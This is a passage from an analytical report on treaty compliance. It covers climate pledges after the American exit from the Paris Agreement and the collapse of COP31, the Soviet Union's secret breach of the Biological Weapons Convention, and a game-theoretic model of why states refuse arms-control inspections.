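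There is better evidence that other countries failed to make up the difference. *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, from the International Energy Agency, states its finding in its title. *The new NDCs for 2035*, from the Dutch government's environmental research agency (PBL), projects that the new pledges leave a wider gap to the Paris goals. The full brief, PBL (2026), explains how this can happen even if every government believes it is doing its part. There are several defensible ways to divide the effort, and if each country picks a different one, all the pledges can look fair and still add up to too little.

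### Warming and money

Current pledges, if fully delivered, would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, according to the UN Environment Programme's October 2026 report. The agency also found that the plans deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the agency now regards a temporary breach of 1.5°C as inevitable.

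Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent research group, also projects 2.6°C of warming under countries' 2030 and 2035 targets. Existing policies alone would lead to 2.7°C. Including governments' binding long-term targets lowers the projection to 2.1°C, and the most optimistic reading of all their announcements lowers it to 1.9°C. The group finds that progress has stalled for five years because advances and setbacks have cancelled out. The United States was a party for most of that period, so its second exit can't have started the stall.

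The UN prefers to compare current warming projections with past ones. Simon Stiell, who heads the climate secretariat, claims in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that the world would be heading for well over 4°C without UN-led cooperation. The fall in projected warming from 4°C to 2.6°C is a big improvement, but not all of it is due to the agreement. Stiell also reports that more than 90 percent of new renewable power projects produce electricity more cheaply than the fossil-fuel alternatives, and governments and companies would have built many of these anyway. But earlier climate policies helped make the technology cheap, so the agreement's share of the improvement is hard to determine.

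The American exit has affected climate finance more directly. Developed countries had promised developing ones $100 billion a year, and according to the UNFCCC draft they exceeded that by a growing margin in 2022, 2023 and 2024, all before the exit. Since then the Trump administration has cancelled $4 billion that the United States had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries, and given up the American seat on the fund's board. Carbon Brief reported that climate finance pledges had fallen by 70 percent as countries gathered for their November 2026 conference.

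European governments also contributed to the shortage. In Nuttall's *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks*, Ireland's former president Mary Robinson complains that the EU now cares more about its defence budget than about paying for climate action. The biggest gap that anyone has clearly filled is a small one in the climate secretariat's core budget. American contributions used to cover about 22 percent of that budget, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to replace them.

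Whether other countries filled the gap in emissions cuts depends on whether one measures renewable growth or projected warming. Sadasivam (2025) describes a world that expanded renewables rapidly under Chinese leadership while the United States isolated itself. Stiell's figures partly support this account, since renewables made up more than 85 percent of the power capacity added worldwide in the latest year. But emissions can stay high even as renewables grow, if the new energy meets new demand instead of replacing coal and gas. The warming projections include this growth and still haven't improved.

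### The failed pact in Antalya

COP31, the UN's 2026 annual climate conference, met in Antalya under a joint Turkish and Australian presidency. It ran two days late, longer than any before it, and ended on 22 November without a cover decision, the overall political statement that the hosts had named the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. At least 32 countries opposed it, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026).

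These governments rejected a proposed text because it was too weak, which suggests that the American exit did not simply make other countries less willing to act.

The conference works by consensus, so a determined group on either side can block a decision. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said in Reuters' *Countries react as COP31 climate talks collapse* (2026) that some parties insisted that the text mention the transition away from fossil fuels, while others threatened to veto any text that did.

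That description leaves open who was being unreasonable. Volcovici and McFarlane (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*, spoke to negotiators from several continents who mainly blamed Saudi resistance to any wording on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' climate policies, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its faults. They estimate that more than 100 developing countries belonged to groups that did not support the EU's demand. That figure is uncertain because it counts whole groups, and a few small island states and least developed countries sided with the EU.

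UN officials differed in tone. Xinhua's *UN chief voices disappointment at COP31 outcome* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres was "deeply disappointed" and warned that people who profit from damage to the planet must not dictate the terms of the fight to save it. Stiell conceded that the pact had failed but argued, perhaps generously, that the conference still sent a strong signal of cooperation.

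The legal damage was limited because the Paris Agreement doesn't require a cover decision and no party's pledge depends on one. Delegates adopted decisions on adaptation, technology, finance and support for workers affected by the energy transition. The work programme for cutting emissions and guidance about what pledges should contain are both central to pledge and review, but according to Chatterjee and Kung, delegates could not agree on either and put them off to the next conference.

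A constructive American delegation might have rescued the pact, although a conference can reach agreement without one. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) describes how the previous conference, in the Brazilian city of Belém, produced a final package with no American delegation. Still, several people in Antalya told Nuttall that a constructive American president can bring China and Saudi Arabia along, and that Europe can't. In 2021, a surprise agreement between Washington and Beijing helped save the Glasgow conference. Biniaz had warned in January 2026 that losing this American "broker" might make agreement harder. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, predicted the opposite, because Trump's negotiators "would have only messed things up". Biniaz had a helpful delegation in mind, which the present administration would not have sent even if the country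 had stayed in the Paris Agreement. The change in American policy therefore probably did more harm in Antalya than the legal withdrawal.

### Obstruction from outside

The United States can still make cooperation harder for the countries that remain. In 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, were considering a framework to cut ships' emissions. The Trump administration threatened tariffs and the loss of visas for countries and negotiators that supported it. The members then postponed the framework for lack of consensus. Oil-producing countries also opposed it, so it is hard to tell how many governments changed their position because of the threats.

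This obstruction came from inside the maritime organisation. The United States is a member and did not list it among the 66 bodies it said in January 2026 it would leave. But a country can threaten tariffs without being a member. This report earlier described trade penalties as a way to make free riding expensive, but here a powerful state threatened to use them against countries that wanted to cooperate.

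Shipping rules were an easier target than Paris pledges because the members had to adopt them together. A government can make a pledge without anyone else's approval, so an outsider that wants to stop pledges has to pressure each government separately. Collective decisions under the UN climate treaties are easier to block because they require consensus. Once the United States has left the convention, it can attend only as an observer, but any member that shares its aims can still withhold consensus.

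### How independent pledges hold together

Depledge argues that the climate regime "will not collapse" without the United States, and the membership figures support her. One reason is that under Paris, France or Brazil can keep the same pledge whether or not the United States has one. Under Kyoto, countries negotiated their targets as part of a bargain with each other, and the carbon market lost value when the United States, its largest likely buyer, left.

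The same feature has a drawback, because a country that offers nothing in exchange for others' cuts has no reason, beyond conscience and reputation, to pledge more than it would have cut alone. In the rough ten-country model from the discussion of Kyoto, a country acting alone cuts 1 tonne, while full cooperation requires 10 tonnes from each. Suppose each country pledges q tonnes and doesn't change its pledge when another drops out.

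1. A country that keeps its pledge gets 10q − q²/2.
2. A country that drops back to 1 tonne while the other nine carry on gets 9q + ½.
3. Its gain from dropping out is therefore (q − 1)²/2.

| Pledge per country (tonnes) | Total payoff for all ten | One country's gain from dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 138.75 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 180 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 40.5 |

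In the top row, each country pledges only what it would have done anyway, so no country gains by leaving and the agreement achieves nothing. If each pledges 1.5 tonnes, the ten countries do almost as well as they would with the stable coalition of three, which gave a total of 143, and mild embarrassment would be enough to hold each of them to its pledge. But the temptation to drop out grows with the square of the extra effort. At 4 tonnes, reputation would have to matter 36 times as much to each government as at 1.5.

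Warming projections have not improved in five years, which suggests that real pledges are near the top of the table. The Paris Agreement still leads governments to file pledges and reports that they probably wouldn't otherwise produce, and some may pledge a little more because others are watching. But the lack of progress suggests that publicity alone will not cut emissions fast enough to meet the agreement's goal. A country could cut emissions much further because clean energy had become cheap, but it would not need a treaty to do that.

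Real pledges are also less independent than those in the model, because many poorer countries' plans depend on money from richer ones. The treaty recognises that more support would allow developing countries to aim higher, and the UNFCCC draft in Antalya tied their ability to strengthen pledges to adequate and predictable support from developed countries. A rich country that leaves and stops paying can therefore weaken what others are able to promise, even if they all remain parties.

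## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

Unlike the countries that openly gave up on the climate treaties, the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention in secret. It had joined the 1972 treaty, which bans germ weapons, and violated it from the day it entered into force in March 1975 until at least March 1992. American officials suspected this within five years but got solid evidence only in 1989, when the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain.

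### What the Convention bans and allows

Under Article I, parties promise never to make, store or obtain germs or toxins unless the kind and amount are justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. Article II requires them to destroy whatever they already have or convert it to peaceful uses.

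The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep the anthrax bacterium to develop a vaccine, but not a weapon. Quantity can be a clue to purpose, though the treaty sets no numerical limits. Biology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so an inspector who found a dangerous germ would still have to work out what it was for.

In practice, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Britain's original draft provided for on-site verification and banned research. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), a government that suspects a violation can consult the suspected country under Article V or ask the UN Security Council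 to investigate under Article VI. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of itself because it was one of the Council's five permanent members.

The parties later agreed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories. Nobody checks these, and talks on an inspection protocol failed in 2001.

### A weapons programme with a civilian front

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. The United States had its own programme until President Nixon ended it in November 1969. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the government signed the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives only a range for the decision, 1969 to 1971, because the Soviet papers from that time are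 still secret.

Three of the expanded programme's four main parts belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The fourth was Biopreparat, a new organisation that presented itself as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The four parts together ran 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Biopreparat made a good cover because the treaty allows the kind of laboratory it claimed to run, and some of its work really was civilian.

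Estimates of the programme's staff range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000. The low figures usually cover Biopreparat alone, while the high ones add the military and the other ministries. Payroll totals also don't separate employees who worked on weapons from those who did ordinary civilian work. Nobody outside Russia can check the numbers against Soviet records. Most of what researchers know comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, and Zilinskas cautions that even its managers weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top.

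### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic struck Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true toll is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, use declassified American reports to trace how suspicion grew:

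1. In October 1979, a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident with many deaths.
2. As more details emerged in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the defence minister had visited.
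3. The analysts concluded that anthrax had probably escaped from the site, though they admitted that their evidence was circumstantial.
4. In March 1980, the Soviet news agency Tass blamed tainted meat and accused Washington of using the story to spur on the arms race.

The satellite images were good evidence of an emergency at a military site, but they couldn't show what had escaped or why the site had it.

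The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He had doubts, because most of the sources were passing on what Soviet doctors had told them, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The tainted-meat story also had some support, since vets had reported anthrax in animals before doctors reported it in people. Washington had also weakened its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin known as "yellow rain", a charge that later investigations failed to substantiate.

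Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, and Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible". He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

Meselson's own team showed that he had been wrong. The Russian government let the team into Sverdlovsk in June 1992, and autopsy slides showed that victims had breathed in the spores. On a second trip in 1993, the researchers mapped where the victims had been. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reports that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that this was "definitive proof".

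The evidence from the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak proved a leak but not a treaty violation, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research on anthrax. Meselson's team thought the amount released was tiny, which was consistent with defensive research. American weapons experts thought it was far larger, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Fifteen years after the outbreak, scientists with access to the city and the victims' tissue could establish where the anthrax came from, but they still needed an insider to tell them its purpose.

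### Defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, and Leitenberg to late October. Pasechnik described a large weapons programme inside supposedly civilian institutes.

In March 1990, the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times over the next year or so. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that it existed, but Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents prove he knew about it. Neither government took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto would have made a complaint fairly pointless.

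Alibek, who defected in 1992, could describe Biopreparat because he had been one of its senior officials. According to Wampler and Blanton, the alarming American claims of the 1980s had understated the programme. Defectors can exaggerate, since their new hosts value them for what they know. But scientists who stayed in Russia later described their own secret work in memoirs and interviews, which makes the general picture hard to dismiss.

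Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention and that the anthrax had come from a weapons site. Later that year, 17 years after the Convention took effect, he said so publicly and issued a decree promising that Russia would comply.

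| Evidence | Years after the treaty took effect | What it could show | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Émigré reports and satellite images, 1979–80 | 4–5 | An emergency at a military site | What had escaped, and the purpose of the work |
| Pasechnik's defection, 1989 | 14 | A weapons programme behind a civilian front | Most of the military's own work |
| Yeltsin's admission, 1992 | 17 | That the state had broken the treaty | Whether the programme had stopped |
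| Alibek's defection, 1992 | 17 | Biopreparat's scale and management | Top-level decisions |
| Meselson's study, 1994 | 19 | That the anthrax came from the military site | Whether the work there was offensive |

Yeltsin complained that some of his experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him, and he could keep his promise to end the programme only if he controlled the people running it. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin left in place the same officials who had advised him to continue it.

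### The visits that ended in 1996

American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. After more defectors reported that work was continuing, the two governments pressed Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, in which it agreed to let them into the military's biological facilities. American and British teams visited non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams toured American and British sites in return. The American and British teams never got into the Russian military laboratories. Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996, and that Yeltsin ignored repeated appeals from President Clinton.

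Funding was more effective than the agreement. American and European programmes paid to convert facilities belonging to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, and foreigners gained access to them in return. Leitenberg is satisfied that these facilities went on to do legitimate civilian work. The defence ministry's three main laboratories took no part and stayed closed to foreigners.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

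The treaty had no inspections, which made cheating look safe. Getting caught might not have done the Soviet Union much harm either. Under the compliance condition described earlier, discovery deters cheating because it ends the other side's restraint. But the United States had given up its weapons before the treaty and didn't resume its programme when it began accusing Moscow in the 1980s. If one side will hold back whatever the other does, even perfect detection won't deter cheating in this way. Soviet leaders couldn't have been sure of American restraint in 1971, though, and they also risked damaging their wider relations with the West.

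A low risk of punishment explains why the Soviets could cheat, but not why they wanted biological weapons. Zilinskas points to the military balance as a motive. In the early 1970s, the Soviet General Staff believed the United States was well ahead overall, and it also worried about China after border fighting in 1969.

Some Soviet officials may have thought they were only keeping up with the United States. In briefings, the KGB had told every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed that the American programme was still running. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained of the visit's "superficiality". As in the earlier missile example, a government that expects its rival to build weapons will arm too, even if it has no wish to take advantage of that rival.

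This explanation fits the laboratory staff better than the leadership. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of journalists, and in two decades Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence chiefs must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. They had a reason not to, since military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for projects that generals favoured.

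From 1965, the FBI and the US Army ran a deception operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from his interviews that it didn't affect the Soviet decision. He may be right, but the false messages arrived while Soviet leaders were making that decision. The Central Committee papers he has seen date from 1986 to 1992, so the fact that they don't mention the operation is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

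The programme also had powerful backers at home. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West. Pasechnik heard from colleagues that Ovchinnikov had written to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to urge a large weapons programme based on modern biotechnology. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that party leaders would not fund ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the remark may be apocryphal. Most of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the decisive figure, but they were not present when the decision was made and may be inclined to credit a fellow scientist. Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff had the final say.

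These interests are probably the best explanation for why the programme persisted. The weapons scientists and officers kept going after a defector had exposed them and their president had ordered them to stop. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. The people who benefited from cheating also controlled much of what their leaders knew about it, so the programme does not fit the simple model of compliance, in which a state is a single player weighing its payoffs.

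### A broken treaty with 189 parties

The Convention is still legally in force, with 189 parties and no end date. It has a withdrawal clause, but the Soviet Union had no reason to use it, since leaving would have warned everyone else. The bargain between the two superpowers failed because one disarmed while the other expanded its arsenal, which the treaty was supposed to prevent.

The Biological Weapons Convention did little to restrain the Soviet Union, although it did push the programme into hiding. Its effect on other parties is harder to judge, because most seem to have complied but many of them never wanted biological weapons. UNODA credits the Convention with a strong norm against the weapons. This is probably partly right, since even governments suspected of violations insist that they comply. But a government that was cheating would also deny it if it wanted others to keep their promises.

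In April 2021 the State Department stated outright for the first time that Russia has an offensive programme, but Washington raised no formal concern under the treaty, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The U.S. State Department (2025) repeats the finding and describes the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled". It also accuses North Korea of having an offensive programme, says Iran has not given up its intention to do offensive research, and raises concerns about Chinese military work on toxins. Its published evidence on Russia consists largely of missing declarations, closed laboratories and building work at an old Soviet weapons institute. This justifies suspicion, but it would also fit a secretive defensive programme. The department may have stronger classified evidence.

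Russia denies wrongdoing, past and present. Its annual declarations report "nothing new to declare", and under Vladimir Putin senior officials again claim that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, despite Yeltsin's admission. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use Article VI, with a complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry now cites newly released American documents, including a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. Such a map doesn't establish a violation, because the Convention allows such research for peaceful purposes.

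In May 2026, Russia accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, notes that Germany failed to submit its annual declaration this year for the first time in 40 years. The council worries that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is becoming a forum for political accusations.

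Outsiders still struggle to find out what happens inside Russian laboratories. In October 2026, the World Health Organization was trying to learn what had killed a worker at a plague research institute in Siberia. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that Russia denied there had been a laboratory accident, although health officials had initially monitored nearly 200 of the worker's contacts. The United States told Moscow that its silence went against its international health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The complaint concerned health rules, not the Convention, and the death may have been unrelated to weapons.

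## Why states refuse the inspections that would expose cheating

Inspectors might have exposed the secret Soviet programme years before a defector did. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why even an honest state may refuse inspections that could confirm its innocence and catch its rivals. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the agreement. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

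### The model, move by move

The model has two states in a dispute. State B could arm, and state A wants to prevent that. In each period, they divide something worth 1 in total.

1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly action ends the game in conflict.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
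3. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A learns of a success at once, because B wants to bargain with its new strength.
4. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ at the start of the next period. Opening up makes τ higher.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm. It stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide the arming, which A expects anyway.

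In a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. Let S be the amount that the deal saves the two sides together, and let G be how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. As before, d is the weight a state puts on the next period. Proposition 2 states that a deal without inspections is possible if and only if

**d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ dλG − k**

The right side is B's expected gain from one secret attempt, minus its cost. The left side is what B risks. A can offer B a reward of at most S, because A would rather end the deal than give more. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, which has probability λ, or if it fails and A detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ). Without inspections, τ depends on A's spies and its own satellites and sensors (its "national technical means").

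Inspections raise τ, but the deal then holds only if A, the state that is watching, still prefers it to a conflict in which it can use what the inspectors saw. In the earlier compliance condition, inspections raise p, the chance of catching a cheat, but also N for A.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of openness would always support a deal, however tempting it was to arm. With perfect detection, a state would immediately see its rival start arming, so it would be no worse off than if it had never made a deal.

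### An illustration with invented numbers

With a discount factor of d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 per period forever is worth 10, so A and B have 10 to divide. If they fight now, A gets 5.5, B gets 4 and the conflict destroys 0.5. A newly armed B would get 8. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.12 and has a 10% chance of success.

Without a deal, B's repeated attempts would cause an average loss of 0.63, more than the 0.5 lost in a conflict, so A fights at once. A deal would avoid the conflict, so S is 0.5, and G is 8 − 4 = 4. The right side of the condition is then 0.24 and the left side is 0.045 + 0.405τ, where τ is the share of failed attempts that A detects. A must therefore detect at least 48 percent of them. If its satellites detect only 20 percent, a deal needs inspectors.

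But B could also shut the inspectors out and arm openly, which would be worth about 4.27 to it. A deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 5.73 for A. If inspections raise A's payoff from fighting above 5.73, A would rather fight than keep the deal.

The table compares a state that keeps few other secrets near its weapons with one that keeps many. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.03 to A's payoff from fighting in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and B loses the same amount.

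| Chance of detection | Few secrets: A's payoff from fighting | Deal? | Many secrets: A's payoff from fighting | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.50 | No, cheating pays | 5.50 | No, cheating pays |
| 40% | 5.56 | No, cheating pays | 5.70 | No, cheating pays |
| 60% | 5.62 | Yes | 5.90 | No, A would fight |
| 80% | 5.68 | Yes | 6.10 | No, A would fight |
| 100% | 5.74 | No, A would fight | 6.30 | No, A would fight |

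With few secrets, any level of detection from about 50 to 98 percent satisfies both sides. With many secrets, A would rather fight once detection passes 43 percent, but deterring B takes at least 56 percent. The level needed to deter B is higher than 48 percent because inspections weaken B, which makes new weapons more valuable to it. So no level of openness satisfies both sides, even though a deal would leave both better off.

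Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be harshest for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for states that keep other secrets in the same places. Checking a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs requires visits to a few large, slow plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, where the work might pass for ordinary explosives testing.

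### Iraq, the interwar talks and the Cold War

Iraq shows that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It blocked UN inspectors almost exclusively at presidential palaces and sites belonging to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

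The evidence about Iraq's motive is strong, because the tapes record private conversations and the obstruction fits the theory. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that the two sides would have avoided war if there had been no trade-off, is less certain. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam for much of this period, so it might have refused any deal that left him in power.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. France insisted on inspections because a country could quickly turn conscripts into an army and civilian aircraft into bombers. Allied supervision of defeated Germany had already shown that inspectors could verify limits on these forces. The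 powers did limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

British cabinet papers are good evidence of Britain's motives, but those motives don't fit the model perfectly. In the model, the danger is that the inspecting state will attack or out-arm the state it inspects. Much of Britain's worry was instead that France, a friendly state, might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

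The Cold War provides the best comparisons, because the United States and the Soviet Union at first failed to reach agreements that they later made. In 1964 they could not agree to freeze their missile and bomber forces. A freeze would have required inspections that neither really wanted. By 1972 satellites could count missile launchers, and the SALT I agreement limited launchers without using inspectors. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s, when the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections and then concluded it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 INF Treaty used narrower inspections. At a missile plant, for example, a sensor could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

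But other things also changed between the failures and the successes. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of missile talks. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix also reports that the United States sometimes proposed inspections because it expected Moscow to refuse, so official proposals don't reliably show what a government would have accepted.

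The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes them important cases, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Missile silos and biotechnology

Two features of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors see that has nothing to do with the treaty.

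| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Missile silos: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accept intrusive inspections | Biotechnology: no verified agreement |

In the early 1960s, Soviet nuclear missiles were hard to distinguish from space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, American analysts could easily tell them apart because the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets took off from large, well-known centres. Better satellites therefore only partly explain why SALT I succeeded where the freeze had failed.

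Biotechnology is in the worst position because it has both military and civilian uses, and medicine, farming and industry all rely on it. Researchers who compared 24 weapons technologies put cyber weapons and drones in the same group, and expect military AI to join them. The only agreement they found in this group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Technology doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The chemical industry also makes dual-use products and reaches into most of the economy, yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention includes inspections, with limits that companies sought in order to protect their trade secrets.

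### The inspection protocol that the United States rejected

From 1995, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add the verification measures the treaty lacked. Under the draft, states would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them and admit investigators after an accusation. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, even with changes.

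The United States had three main objections. It said the protocol would do little to expose or deter a determined cheat. It also feared the protocol would reveal secrets of its biodefence programme and of its drug and biotechnology companies. Finally, it thought the protocol could weaken the export controls that a group of mostly Western suppliers applied to germs and equipment. Several developing countries wanted to loosen those controls, which they saw as a barrier to peaceful trade.

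The same inspections can be both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive to accept. In the illustration, a state with many secrets faces this problem at 50 percent detection. That rate is too low to deter cheating, but the inspections needed to reach it already reveal too much for the state to be safe.

Washington's concern about biodefence was probably sincere. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the appendix, conclude that it gave up the chance to inspect Russian biodefence sites mainly to keep its own from being inspected. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial parts. Officials called the projects defensive, but inspectors would have struggled to tell them from weapons work.

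The American drug industry opposed routine visits because it feared losing trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman's model counts only military losses, so commercial losses make a deal even harder to reach than the model predicts.

Supporters of the protocol, including European governments, replied that inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. The earlier compliance condition supports this argument. They also noted that the draft let a host restrict what visitors saw, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already did. That is a good answer to concerns about trade secrets but is less convincing about detection, because a laboratory can regrow a weapon from a tiny sample, whereas a useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material.

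The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that some delegates wanted to continue without the United States.

### Who decides what is adequate

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) attributes disputes over verification mainly to domestic politics. In this view, how much verification is adequate depends on what a government needs to win enough support at home, not on a technical standard. Opponents of a treaty can therefore demand more monitoring than the other side will ever grant.

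Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic factions differ mainly in how likely and how dangerous they think cheating would be. If inspections carried no security risk, a government could accept the level of inspection its most suspicious faction wanted. This argument holds for sceptics who would support a well-monitored treaty, but not for people who oppose any treaty, since they can keep raising their demands.

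The protocol's fate gives each side some support. In 1998 President Clinton called for an international inspection system for biological weapons, and the Bush administration rejected the draft six months after taking office. American laboratories had hardly changed in that time, so the change of government must have mattered. But security worries long predated both administrations. In 1984, when the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded inspections of government sites for chemical weapons, the intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department objected that the United States couldn't accept such inspections itself. Security concerns probably limit how much openness a government can offer, while domestic politics affects whether it looks for a deal within those limits.

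Vaynman argues that a closely monitored agreement may become worth the risk when political upheaval in a rival country makes observers less certain that the rival will cheat.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

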